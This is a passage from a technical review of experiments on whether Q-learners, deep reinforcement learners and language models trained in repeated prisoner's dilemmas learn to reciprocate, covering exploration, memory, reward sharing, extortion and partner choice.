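In the main setting, random exploration alone visits each cell of the Q-table about 20 times. Kasberger and colleagues varied this number from 4 to 1,000. Across the four favourable games combined, tit-for-tat's share stayed between 5% and 15%. Win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily with the number of visits and was the most common strategy from 100 visits upwards, while win-shift, lose-shift eventually declined. In another test, they kept the exploration rate at 5% or higher. The table gives the resulting cooperation rates.

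| R | γ | Main setting | 50 times as many random visits | Exploration always at least 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.90 | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 38% | 8% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 39% | 20% | 3% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| 48 | 0.90 | 66% | 81% | 84% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 60% | 91% | 92% |

Exploration raises cooperation to the human level or slightly above it where the rewards for cooperating are high, but eliminates most cooperation elsewhere.

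The results for R = 32 agree with the theory better than Kasberger and colleagues suggest. Win-stay, lose-shift is not subgame-perfect (an equilibrium from every state, including those that players reach only by mistake) in this game, because defecting on a partner who uses it gains 18 points and loses only 7, as calculated earlier. Kasberger and colleagues say that it is subgame-perfect, and that 92% of their agents always defected despite this with γ = 0.95 and the most exploration. Under the main setting, 10% of agents learned win-stay, lose-shift anyway, presumably because they stopped exploring before they found out that it could not deter defection.

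The previous section compared the margins by which the better action leads in each strategy. That comparison led to the prediction that, at γ = 0.9, learners who keep exploring would mostly defect if R = 40 and mostly cooperate if R = 48. With exploration of at least 5%, they did so, cooperating 3% and 84% of the time respectively. But at R = 40 and γ = 0.95, these learners cooperated 74% of the time, even though the same comparison favours always-defect by 13 to 4.25. The margins ignore exploration and how learners arrive at a strategy, so one or both must matter here.

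Convergence in these experiments does not establish that an agent has found a best reply, or that it would keep the same strategy if learning resumed. During the 100 million quiet rounds, an agent learns nothing about states it no longer visits, so tit-for-tat can survive in a finished table even though it does not prescribe the best moves after a defection. A converged table does show exactly how the agent would respond in each state.

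It also doesn't show how the agents got there, which Kasberger and colleagues deliberately left out of their analysis. The theory in the previous section helps only a little, because Usui and Ueda let the players learn in turn, each against a fixed co-player. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out this difference and studies agents that both learn at once, as Q-learners do in practice.

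### Learning rates and starting values

Kasberger and colleagues found that a low learning rate reduces cooperation. At α = 0.05, about 70% of agents in the four favourable games always defected, compared with about 20% at every higher rate they tried. This seems to contradict Ding and colleagues, whose agents cooperated best at low rates.

The likely explanation is how long the agents explored. Ding and colleagues' agents explored for millions of rounds, which gave slow learners time to correct their estimates. In Kasberger and colleagues' main setting, exploration had nearly ended after 9,000 rounds. Every stored value had started close to 6/(1 − γ), half of what a player would earn by cooperating with a constant defector forever. A slow learner may still have undervalued cooperation when it stopped trying that action.

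Kasberger and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other sets of starting values at α = 0.15, and conclude that starting values matter less than exploration. The mix of strategies stayed broadly the same, but the effect of raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 at R = 48 depended on the starting values. In the main experiment, this change lowered cooperation from 66% to 60%, which they attribute to the spread of win-shift, lose-shift. Cooperation also dropped with the lowest of the five alternatives, but with the other four it stayed level or rose, reaching 75% with the highest. The apparent harm from a longer horizon may therefore come from values that started low and had too little time to adjust.

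Turning exploration off can also change how a pair plays after its behaviour has stabilised. Ding and colleagues did this and found that exploration had been raising cooperation in some games, lowering it in others and making no difference in the rest. They compared observed cooperation with the rate expected from the cycles that pairs fall into once exploration ends. However, the text swaps the rates for two of these cycles. It gives 75% for alternating between CC and DD, which should be 50%, and 50% for the cycle with one tolerant agent, which should be 75%. If the calculations also used the swapped rates, the reported effect sizes are unreliable.

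### Remembering two or three rounds

In their main setting, Kasberger and colleagues mostly found less cooperation among agents with longer memories, even though an agent that remembers two rounds can punish for longer or overlook a single defection. At R = 48 and γ = 0.9, cooperation fell from 66% with one round of memory to 59% with two and 52% with three. The researchers slowed the decline of exploration for longer memories so that every cell still received about 20 random visits.

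Longer memory increased the estimated share of the tit-for-tat family, which includes tit-for-two-tats, a strategy that defects only after the opponent defects twice in a row. At R = 40 and γ = 0.9, the family's share rose from about 15% with one round of memory to 37% with two, then fell to 19% with three. These figures come from strategy estimation, which fits agents with longer memories less well. When R was 48, win-shift, lose-shift and its longer-memory versions remained the largest group.

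Ordinary win-stay, lose-shift nearly disappeared with longer memory. In the four favourable games, its share fell from 10–19% with one round of memory to no more than about 2% with two or three. Ueda proved that it remains a resting point however many rounds the learners remember, so a strategy can be stable once both players have it even though learners seldom reach it. With two rounds there are 16 states instead of four, and the agents have to learn the right response in all of them.

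Much more exploration reverses the effect on cooperation. With 1,000 random visits per cell and two rounds of memory, pairs cooperated in 97% of rounds at R = 40 and γ = 0.95, and in nearly every round at R = 48 with γ at 0.9 or 0.95. People cooperated in 83% to 89% of rounds in these games. Simple Q-learners can therefore cooperate more than people do, given enough experience and a game that rewards cooperation. At R = 40 and γ = 0.9, however, the same agents cooperated in only 17% of rounds. The published table of strategy shares for longer memories covers only the main exploration setting, so it does not show whether the near-perfect cooperation depends on retaliation.

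### Changing partners during training

In all of these experiments, each agent played the same co-player throughout. Human participants changed partners, so Kasberger and colleagues also trained Q-learners on a series of separate games. Each game ended at random, after an expected 1/(1 − γ) rounds, and the Q-table had an extra state for the opening move.

When the same two agents met again in every game, little changed. The strategies win-shift, lose-shift and win-stay, lose-shift still produced most of the cooperation. When agents were drawn at random from a group of ten after each game, cooperation stayed below 10% unless γ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. The win-shift, lose-shift strategy disappeared, and win-stay, lose-shift was no longer important. Most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger.

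The loss of win-shift, lose-shift makes sense, since that strategy arises when two agents change their behaviour at about the same time. An agent that starts cooperating after DD with one partner will soon meet others that still defect after DD, and will earn 12 from them. Grim trigger also does less damage when games end, because an accidental defection ruins only the rest of the current game. This can't fully explain its success, however, because games also ended for the pairs that stayed together. Kasberger and colleagues add that groups of ten trained for longer, since all ten agents had to settle, and that this may explain some of the difference.

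Reciprocity could have been profitable in these groups, even though cooperation was low. At R = 48 and γ = 0.9, grim trigger earns more than always-defect if at least 6% of partners play grim trigger and the rest always defect, so one reciprocator among an agent's nine possible partners would be enough. The learners still cooperated in less than 10% of rounds, which suggests that the first reciprocators are hard to produce. Varied partners do not help produce them if all of those partners are learning to defect.

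When agents change partners, fewer of them cooperate, but those that do mostly use a reciprocal strategy called grim trigger, which withdraws cooperation from defectors. Once either player has defected, a grim-trigger player keeps defecting even if its partner cooperates again. Pairs that train together cooperate more, often through habits that depend on one particular co-player having learned the same thing.

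Q-learners that play several others at once learn a weaker kind of conditional behaviour. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 Q-learners on a grid and had each choose one move against all its neighbours, knowing only how many of them had cooperated in the last round. The more neighbours had cooperated, the larger the share of agents that preferred to cooperate. Overall cooperation was highest with three neighbours. Even then, the average agent valued defection above cooperation in every state, so the conditional cooperators were a minority.

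With one neighbour, the agents cooperated only when they explored. Unlike players in the two-player game, most of these agents were watching someone who was not watching them, because each agent drew its neighbour separately from the four nearest, and that neighbour would have drawn it in return only a quarter of the time. Their responses therefore could not have influenced how that neighbour treated them.

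## When do neural-network learners come to reciprocate?

A neural network can use information from a whole match, so it can represent far more strategies than a small Q-table. This extra capacity does not by itself lead agents to reciprocate, and in experiments so far, their training partners have mattered more.

### Learners that meet only each other

Selfish policy-gradient agents that train only against one another usually learn to defect. Baker used PPO to train copies of one recurrent network, each to maximize its own reward, in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2. The copies learned to defect in every round. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found the same result with pairs of separate networks and payoffs half as large. One of their two algorithms was A2C, a close relative of A3C.

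Bertrand and colleagues got the opposite result with deep Q-learning, which replaces the Q-table with a network that estimates the same values. Both players used one small network with 32 hidden units. It first played about 500 training iterations against a random opponent and then played itself, while exploration fell from 50% to 1%. In five runs, it moved from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift.

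The network took a different route from the learner in their theorems, which starts out defecting after CD and never stops. The network began to cooperate after CD, then after DD and CC, and only went back to defecting after CD around iteration 6,000. Because it lost retaliation and then relearned it, this is better evidence of emergent retaliation than the theorems give. The network also had enough experience to learn from, since at 1% exploration a batch of 16,384 rounds contains about 300 in which exactly one player explores.

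The games' payoffs explain part of the contrast. In Baker's game, a defector gains 2 points and then loses 2 in the round of mutual defection that follows, so win-stay, lose-shift cannot deter defection at any γ below 1. The same is true of Weis and colleagues' game. Bertrand and colleagues used T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8, so a defector gains 0.2 and then loses 1.6, and win-stay, lose-shift is a resting point at any γ above 0.125. Their text gives γ as 0.6 and their list of settings gives 0.8, both well above that threshold.

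The payoffs cannot be the whole explanation, because language models trained by policy gradients have also learned to defect in games with more favourable payoffs. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, 2025) trained pairs of language models as a baseline for agents designed to steer how others learn. Both players started from gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Each saw the rules and both players' last moves, and PPO updated them separately after every 20-round episode. Across five runs, the pairs settled on mutual defection, with an average payoff of 1.00 each. The payoffs reported for other pairings imply that T was about 4, R about 3 and S about 0, which would make win-stay, lose-shift a resting point at any γ above about 0.5.

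The same models did badly even in a stag hunt, where there is no temptation to defect. Mutual cooperation pays the most in this game, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who plays safe. Nine out of ten pairs settled on playing safe. A learner therefore also gives up on cooperation if its partner does not yet cooperate reliably.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open language models that were initially inclined to cooperate. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each game's result with the results of other games that had the same starting conditions. The prompts called the two actions A and B and did not mention the prisoner's dilemma. Average rewards fell to the level of mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and in two games about dividing items.

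In one of the dividing games, each player says how many of each item it wants, and if the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 points each to Ann and 1 to Bob, and ten books, worth 1 to Ann and 10 to Bob. If each claims only the items it values more, both earn 100. If both claim everything, they get half of each item and earn 55. If only Ann claims everything, she earns 105 and Bob earns 50. The models became greedy even though defecting gains a player 5 points and mutual greed loses each player 45, a ratio very close to that in Bertrand and colleagues' game.

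| Study | Learners | Win-stay, lose-shift needs γ above | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, selfish baseline | PPO, shared network | Impossible | Mutual defection |
| Weis and colleagues, learners only | A2C and a model-based method, separate networks | Impossible | Mutual defection |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | PPO, separately trained language models | About 0.5 | Mutual defection |
| Piche and colleagues, dividing items | GRPO, language models | About 0.11 in the example | Mutual greed |
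| Bertrand and colleagues | Deep Q-learning, shared network | 0.125 | Win-stay, lose-shift |

The learning algorithm probably matters too, together with its starting values. In Bertrand and colleagues' game with γ = 0.6, training against a random player gives a value of 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating. Permanent mutual defection is worth only 5, so two defecting Q-learners end up trying cooperation again, as in the self-play example earlier. (In a network the values of different states are linked, so the process is less tidy than in a table.)

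A policy-gradient learner has no such stored value to return to. After enough mutual defection, the reward it predicts falls to what mutual defection yields, so defecting does about as well as predicted and nothing pushes the agent back towards cooperation. Starting with cooperative agents does not help much either, as the language models show. If those agents do not retaliate, the first thing a selfish learner can discover is that defecting against them brings a higher reward.

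Sharing a network is not enough for cooperation, since Baker's defecting agents shared one. Sharing may help Q-learners in particular, because two copies that both take the highest-valued action switch to cooperation together. Copies of a policy that outputs probabilities draw their moves separately, so one often cooperates alone and scores lower than if it had defected. None of these studies varied the game, algorithm, starting values and network sharing one at a time, so it is not clear how much each contributes. Training Bertrand and colleagues' agent as two separate networks would be an obvious next experiment.

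### Gifts from unknown givers

Reciprocity is even harder when agents cannot see who helped them. *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards, 2025) presents a game inspired by Manitokan, effigies at which Plains Indigenous peoples left surplus goods for passing travellers. Four agents move around a 30 × 30 grid with a different kind of berry in each quarter and a place in the centre to leave berries for others. At the end of an episode, each agent receives a reward that grows exponentially with the number of kinds it has collected. There is a small penalty for every step.

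Reciprocity did not emerge, despite the paper's title. The agents trained for 7,000 episodes in each of ten runs. They dropped some berries early on, but the drop rate fell to almost zero. They also held on to their berries for longer and longer until about episode 3,000. They mostly stayed in their own quarter.

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the underlying problem in a related game where agents leave keys for one another. It argues that if the recipient never learns that another agent left the key, it essentially cannot give that agent credit, so it has nobody to repay. The giver then gets no reward that it could trace back to its gift.

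But the berry experiment does not isolate this problem. An agent that rarely leaves its own quarter also misses berries it could have collected for itself, so poor exploration may explain much of the result. The paper's figures also label the algorithm MAPPO, a version of PPO that usually lets agents pool information during training. If that label is right, the agents failed to share even with more information during training than independent learners have.

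### Partners that already reciprocate

If reciprocating benefits a learner only among reciprocators, a designer can add some to the training population. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, did this with Q-learners that remembered two rounds. These learners used tables rather than neural networks, but the results help to show how training partners affect what a learner learns. Forty-nine learners trained alongside 49 fixed "mentors", and about half of each learner's games were against a mentor. Seven mentors played each of seven strategies: tit-for-tat, a generous version of it that forgives 30% of defections, win-stay-lose-shift, and four others that punish in more elaborate ways. No mentor cooperated or defected unconditionally.

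The researchers call the strategy they found memory-two bilateral reciprocity. It copies the opponent's last move, except that it cooperates after two successive rounds of mutual defection and forgives an opponent that defected on it in the opening round. *Exploring Dominant Strategies in Evolutionary Games*, the supplement to an earlier version of the study, gives the full table of responses. After two full rounds, the strategy cooperates in all eight states where the opponent has just cooperated and in one of the eight where the opponent has just defected. By analogy with the index of reciprocity used for memory-one strategies, it scores 0.875.

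It also passes the probe test whether it opens with cooperation or defection. Over ten rounds against always-defect, it defects six times if it opens with cooperation and seven times if it opens with defection. Against always-cooperate, it never defects in the first case and defects once in the second.

The strategy does not forgive every accidental defection. If two players using it have cooperated for several rounds and one defects by accident, neither exception applies, so each copies the other's last move and they take turns defecting, just as two tit-for-tat players would. Su and colleagues still found that the strategy took over most simulated populations when players made the wrong move 1% of the time. At 5%, it shared dominance with generous tit-for-tat.

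The learners' reward also depended partly on their opponent's score. For each round they received 80% of their payoff, plus a bonus of 20% of their average payoff in the game if they had not scored less than their opponent. The payoffs in training were T = 3, R = 2, P = 0.1 and S = 0, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. If the reward were the payoff alone, steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat mentor would be worth 4, and so would taking turns with it at defecting. With the bonus scheme, steady cooperation is still worth 4 but taking turns is worth only 3.8, so steady cooperation is the better choice.

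Learners came to reciprocate in only some training runs when they rarely met mentors (partners that already reciprocate), and in more runs when they met them often. So learners can pick up reciprocity from mentors, but this does not explain where the first reciprocators come from.

### Not knowing who is a friend

Baker changed whose rewards the agents cared about and hid some of that information from them. The population contained no fixed reciprocators.

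At the start of each training episode, the program randomly divides the agents into groups. Within a group, each agent's reward becomes a randomly weighted average of its own payoff and those of the other members. Each agent sees only its own noisy copy of the weights and the noise level, which is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, σ_max. The final tests have no reward sharing or noise, and the agents are told this.

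To see what sharing does, let w be the weight an agent gives to its co-player's payoff. In Baker's game, cooperating always costs the agent 2 points and gives the co-player 4. This changes the agent's training reward by

$$-2(1-w) + 4w = 6w - 2,$$

which is positive if w is above 1/3. An agent that shares equally (w = 1/2) does best to cooperate whatever its co-player does, and one that shares nothing does best to defect, unless its co-player responds to how it plays. If both know the weights exactly, neither needs to watch the other. This probably explains Baker's finding that reciprocity never appeared when the agents shared equally and had no uncertainty.

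When an agent is uncertain about the weights, it can learn from its co-player's behaviour. A co-player that cooperates may know the weights more accurately, so its cooperation suggests that the two are in the same group and that cooperating in return will be beneficial. Once some agents respond in this way, even a selfish agent can gain by cooperating with them. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that doubts about a co-player's strategy or payoffs can sustain cooperation between rational players even when they know which round is last.

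Baker's results fit this account. Over ten runs, agents trained this way cooperated with copies of themselves, and they defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. With more uncertainty, reciprocity appeared sooner and was more stable.

Further experiments support the role of private information. When both agents saw the same noisy weights with the same noise level, they never learned to reciprocate and ended up always defecting. An agent in this setting could learn nothing new about the weights from its co-player's moves. When the agents had equal noise levels but saw different noisy weights, they learned to cooperate, though with weaker reciprocity. In most of the experiments, each agent also had a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version from the same training run, which Baker found greatly stabilised reciprocity.

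Baker also ran the two tests for indirect reciprocity described earlier. In the simpler test, an agent has only watched its opponent play someone else. Agents trained with uncertainty usually treated the opponent the way they had seen it treat others. Selfish agents and agents that shared rewards without uncertainty never learned to do this.

In the harder test, some agents cooperated up to 60% more with a familiar partner than with the constant defector that partner had just played. The results varied between runs and depended on uncertainty and on frequent play against earlier versions of the agents. Baker later added that reputations formed much more reliably when some agents could benefit from others' losses during training.

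### Does sharing rewards make reciprocity less emergent?

Baker's agents were not independent learners during training, because their rewards depended on one another's payoffs. The part of the network that estimated how well an agent was doing also received the true weights and the other agents' observations as input. PPO uses that part only in training, so the finished policy acted without this information, but it learned from better feedback than an independent learner would have.

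However, much of the training was selfish. With two agents, the random grouping separates them in half of all episodes, and each then earns only its own payoff. If reciprocating had lowered an agent's own payoff in those episodes, training would have discouraged it whenever the agents could tell that they were in separate groups. It is plausible, then, that shared rewards were needed to start reciprocity and that self-interest helped to maintain it. A direct test would be to train the finished agents further in the purely selfish game and see whether they still reciprocate.

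Baker also found that, in most environments, agents generally did better in the selfish tests when the program marked their information as unreliable, even though it was accurate. This suggests that their cooperation does not come from self-interest alone and may depend partly on the possibility that the other agent is a friend.

In the larger games Cleanup and Harvest, agents trained with Baker's method may have cooperated without reciprocating. They earned high collective rewards, but uncertainty, which had encouraged agents to watch each other in the prisoner's dilemma, made no important difference. Baker reports only collective rewards for these games, so we can't tell whether the agents reciprocated.

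### Random partners and mutual extortion

Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without sharing rewards or supplying partners designed to reciprocate. Their agents played half of their matches against another learner and half against a fixed memory-one strategy. The strategy's five cooperation probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, were drawn at random. An agent saw the whole history of the current match but was not told which kind of partner it had. Matches lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1.

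Some agents used A2C and were ordinary independent learners that maximised their own reward. The others used predictive policy improvement, in which an agent trains a network to predict the moves and rewards in a match, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favours the actions with better predicted results. With both methods, agents learned to cooperate with each other across ten runs.

Weis and colleagues tested each step of the proposed explanation separately. An agent that meets many strategies has to work out during the match which one it is facing. When they trained an agent only against random fixed strategies, it learned to identify its opponent's strategy and quickly moved towards the best reply. This adaptation resembles learning, but it takes place in the network's memory during a single match, while its weights stay the same.

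An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner lets its partner earn more by cooperating than by defecting, but keeps most of the gain. Suppose it cooperates in 80% of rounds if its partner always cooperates, and hardly ever if the partner defects. The partner then earns 0.6 per round by cooperating, compared with about 0 by defecting, while the extortioner earns 1.2 from a cooperating partner. Weis and colleagues froze their adaptive agent and trained new agents against it, and these learned to extort it. Those using predictive policy improvement earned about 0.9 per round, and the A2C agents about 1.25.

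The researchers then trained two extortioners against each other. Each made it worthwhile for the other to cooperate, so both cooperated more as a match went on, and training strengthened this tendency. With A2C, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

In the full experiment, these steps happen together. The random partners force each agent to keep adapting during a match, which makes it vulnerable to extortion by other learners. As their weights change over many matches, the agents all learn to extort one another, and this mutual extortion pushes them towards cooperation.

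Two comparisons support this explanation. Agents that trained only with another learner ended in mutual defection. Agents that trained with the full mixture of partners also ended in mutual defection if a label at the start of each match gave the exact probabilities of the partner's fixed strategy or indicated that the partner was a learner. An agent with this information does not need to work out how its partner behaves, and it can learn a separate response for other learners. The agents therefore needed varied partners and, as in Baker's experiments, uncertainty about those partners.

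The comparison without random partners is cleaner for A2C than for predictive policy improvement. Agents using predictive policy improvement normally began by learning to predict matches between random fixed strategies. In this comparison, the researchers replaced those matches with random moves, so both the partners and the initial training changed.

### Do these agents punish defectors?

Weis and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on whether these agents reciprocate, having recorded how the agents played within a match partway through training. The agents defected heavily against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat but cooperated more with other learners as the match went on, so they were clearly treating partners differently. However, the researchers do not report how the fully trained agents respond to a constant defector, or to a single defection after a period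 of cooperation.

They probably punish defectors. Half of their matches were against random strategies, and cooperating with a partner that always defects earns one point less per round than defecting. Also, extortion works only if the extortioner withholds cooperation from a partner that defects.

It is less certain that these learners return kindness. The best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to defect in every round, so an agent that has learned to find best replies should exploit it. With a partner that responds only to the agent's last move, cooperating lowers the agent's score by 1 point now, and each extra act of cooperation by the partner raises it by 2. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating next by more than about 0.5. If the partner's probabilities of cooperating after the agent cooperates and after it defects are random,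 this happens about one time in eight. Training with such partners mostly teaches an agent to defect unless the partner makes cooperation worthwhile.

A probe test with constant partners could therefore be misleading. An agent that perfectly best-responds to its partner would soon defect against both always-defect and always-cooperate, so it would show almost no reciprocity on the test, even though it would cooperate with tit-for-tat. Its cooperation depends on whether the partner responds to its actions rather than on how often the partner has cooperated. To detect this, a tester would need to add tit-for-tat to the set of partners and force a defection between two trained agents that had settled into cooperation.

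## Does being able to leave a partner lead learners to reciprocate?

In the experiments described so far, agents could not choose their partners. In some, the experimenters changed the partners, and Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners then mostly stopped cooperating. An agent that can leave its partner can respond to defection by leaving as well as by defecting in return. Populations of selfish learners with this option have ended up mostly cooperating, but it is less clear how much of that cooperation is reciprocal.

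### A game that either partner can end

The population starts in random pairs. Each pair plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and then each agent decides whether to stay or leave. If both stay, they play again. If either leaves, both go into a pool, and the program pairs the agents in the pool at random for the next round. Each agent must play at least one round with its new partner before it can leave.

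Each agent therefore learns a rule for leaving as well as a rule for its moves. If the decision to leave depends only on the partner's last move, four rules are possible. Under **out-for-tat**, an agent leaves if its partner defected and stays if its partner cooperated. Reverse out-for-tat does the opposite, and the other two rules are always-stay and always-leave.

Out-for-tat can itself be a form of reciprocity. An agent that always cooperates but follows out-for-tat never changes its move, so its reciprocity index is 0. Yet it helps a cooperative partner indefinitely and a defector for only one round. A probe test that forces the agent to keep playing the same opponent would not detect this reciprocity.

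### When agents could see a stranger's last move

The first studies gave agents information about partners they had never met. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), every agent saw everyone's last move and picked a partner from the whole population, and the chosen agent could not refuse. The agents first learned to defect, then to pick recent cooperators and exploit them, and then to retaliate. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy, but agents that always cooperated earned the most. When a tit-for-tat agent punished a defector, its last visible move was a defection, so others avoided it.

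Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, removed agents' ability to choose a partner but let them leave one. Agents still saw a new partner's last move. They learned to defect within 500 episodes, then learned to leave defectors, and began learning to cooperate at about episode 3,000. Cooperation reached nearly 80% by episode 100,000 and settled at around 85%. Leung and Turrini argue that out-for-tat, which responds to defection by leaving, is easier to learn than tit-for-tat because an agent benefits from staying with a cooperator whether it intends to cooperate or exploit, and loses nothing by leaving a defector.

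In both studies, a stranger's last move had been made with a different partner. An agent that copied that move was reciprocating indirectly, so these results depend on a public record of agents' moves.

### Starting with no information

Russell and colleagues removed that record in the experiment with 20 Q-learners described earlier. An agent had no information about its partner when they first met. In later rounds with that partner, it used a separate policy and had access to the partner's last move. Each episode lasted 20 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When a pair split up, neither agent kept any memory of their interaction.

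The agents updated their values towards the total reward they collected over the rest of the episode. If an agent defected and its partner left as a result, the later losses therefore lowered the value of that defection directly, rather than gradually as in ordinary Q-learning. The agents could not see the round number, so they could not learn to defect when an episode was about to end.

Over 20 simulations, learning went through five phases.

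| Episodes | At a first meeting | From the second round on |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Agents learn to defect, and then either to stay or to leave only a cooperator | Always-defect and tit-for-tat start to appear, and most agents leave whatever the partner did |
| 100–10,000 | Little change | Moves shift towards defection, while some agents start to leave only defectors |
| 10,000–100,000 | Little change | Out-for-tat becomes the most common rule for leaving |
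| 100,000–1 million | Little change | Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat overtake always-defect |
| After 1 million | Most agents defect and then stay | Most agents play always-cooperate or tit-for-tat, and follow always-stay or out-for-tat |

As in Leung and Turrini's study, agents learned to leave defectors before they learned to cooperate, but they learned to leave much more slowly. With no public record, leaving a defector usually means another round of defection with a stranger, so the benefit of leaving comes later.

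Mutual cooperation reached 75% by episode 5 million and stayed at about that level. Roughly 25% of agents still changed partners after each round, so about a quarter of all games were first meetings, in which most agents defect. A rate of 75% is therefore close to the maximum for this population, and agents that stayed together must have cooperated nearly all the time.

When the program instead rematched everyone at random after every round, the agents quickly learned to defect. Random matching does not always lead to defection. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 learners on networks and matched them at random with their neighbours. On densely connected networks, nearly all runs ended in mutual defection. On some sparse networks, where long chains of neighbours separated most agents, mutual defection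 stayed below 60%. Their game was also more favourable to cooperation, since a player gained only 0.1 points by defecting on a cooperator and lost 0.4 when both defected.

### Why being left is costly

Under random matching, a defector doesn't lose a future with its partner, because it would be matched with someone else anyway. When agents can choose whether to stay or leave, they can keep a good partner, and defecting puts that at risk.

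Suppose that all agents defect on strangers, and that a new partner then cooperates in the second round with probability q. An agent that always defects earns 1 in the first round. In the second it earns 5 if the partner cooperates and 1 if not. If the two then part and the defector starts again with someone else, it earns on average

$$\frac{1 + 5q + (1-q)}{2} = 1 + 2q$$

per round. An agent in a lasting cooperative pair earns 3. If half of new partners cooperate in the second round, the defector earns only 2. But if all of them do, it also earns 3, and over a 20-round episode it even comes out slightly ahead, with 60 points against 58. With these payoffs, the threat of leaving deters defection only if new partners are not too easy to exploit.

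Cooperators become harder to exploit for two reasons. Tit-for-tat agents respond to a defection in the first round by defecting in the second, and as cooperators settle into lasting pairs, defectors make up more of the pool of available partners. In one simulation that Russell and colleagues followed in detail, all the cooperators had paired up by episode 5 million, leaving the defectors with one another.

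Defection at first meetings persists because it earns 1 or 2 points more than cooperating, and most agents then stay with the stranger whatever it did. An agent that opened with cooperation would usually earn 0, and a partner following reverse out-for-tat would leave right after exploiting it. Defecting at first meetings also protects cooperation later on, because if strangers cooperated with one another, a defector could move to a new partner after every round and earn 5 each time.

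Researchers call these opening defections a hazing period. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) calculates how long it must be in a simpler model, where each player follows a fixed sequence of moves and the sequence starts again whenever the two players' moves differ. Deviating from cooperation gains T − R once. The player then has to repeat the n opening defections, each of which costs it R − P. For very patient players, cooperation is stable if

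$$n > \frac{T-R}{R-P}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1, so two opening defections are necessary. The learners in the population needed only one. This fits the calculation, because in the simpler model a player who restarts knows that cooperation will follow, while a learner that loses its partner may meet a defector next.

Russell and colleagues also gave their agents a separate policy for the second round. Most agents then defected in the first two rounds and cooperated only from the third. Mutual cooperation fell to about 60% after 10 million episodes. The researchers attribute the drop to the greater variety of strategies, which makes it harder to tell good partners from exploitable ones. Part of the drop also comes from each new partnership starting with two rounds of defection rather than one.

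### Reciprocal moves or sorting?

The option to leave can produce cooperation because agents respond to defection with their moves or because cooperators end up playing one another. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) found that both matter in an evolutionary model. Leaving lets a defector escape punishment by its partner, but it also lets the partner escape the defector. Overall, the option to leave increased cooperation considerably, partly because cooperators became more likely to meet one another.

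Sorting can work even without any reciprocal moves. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which applies whatever its partner did. The researchers impose the rule that a pair stays together only if both cooperated. A cooperating partner is worth b points, and defecting always gains c. An agent that cooperates can keep a cooperative partner, while one that defects always gets a random replacement. In an episode of two rounds, the total advantage of cooperating is

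$$b \times \text{variance} - 2c,$$

where the variance is that of the probabilities of cooperating across the population. If everyone cooperates half the time, the variance is 0 and there is nothing to gain from keeping a partner. If half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the rest 10%, the variance is 0.16. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the values in the paper's simulations, cooperating is then better by 0.28 points.

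The simulated populations split into a group of cooperators and a group of defectors. When pairs always stayed together or always split up, everyone ended up defecting. Sorting alone can therefore sustain cooperation, but this game made that very easy. A probability can't have a variance above 0.25, so with two rounds b must be more than eight times c (the paper says four times). In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperating partner is worth only 3 or 4 points (b) and defecting gains 1 or 2 (c). Longer episodes relax the requirement, so the theory does not rule out that sorting produced most of the cooperation there too.

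Always-cooperate survived alongside tit-for-tat, which might suggest that the unconditional cooperators depended on the reciprocators for protection. The moves of each kind of pair show that the reciprocators also depended on the unconditional cooperators. The moves in the table are based on the assumption that agents defect at a first meeting and then follow their labels exactly.

| Strategies from the second round on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, if still together |
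|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate and always-cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat | Both defect | Only always-cooperate cooperates | Both cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect |
| Always-cooperate and always-defect | Both defect | Only always-cooperate cooperates | Only always-cooperate cooperates |

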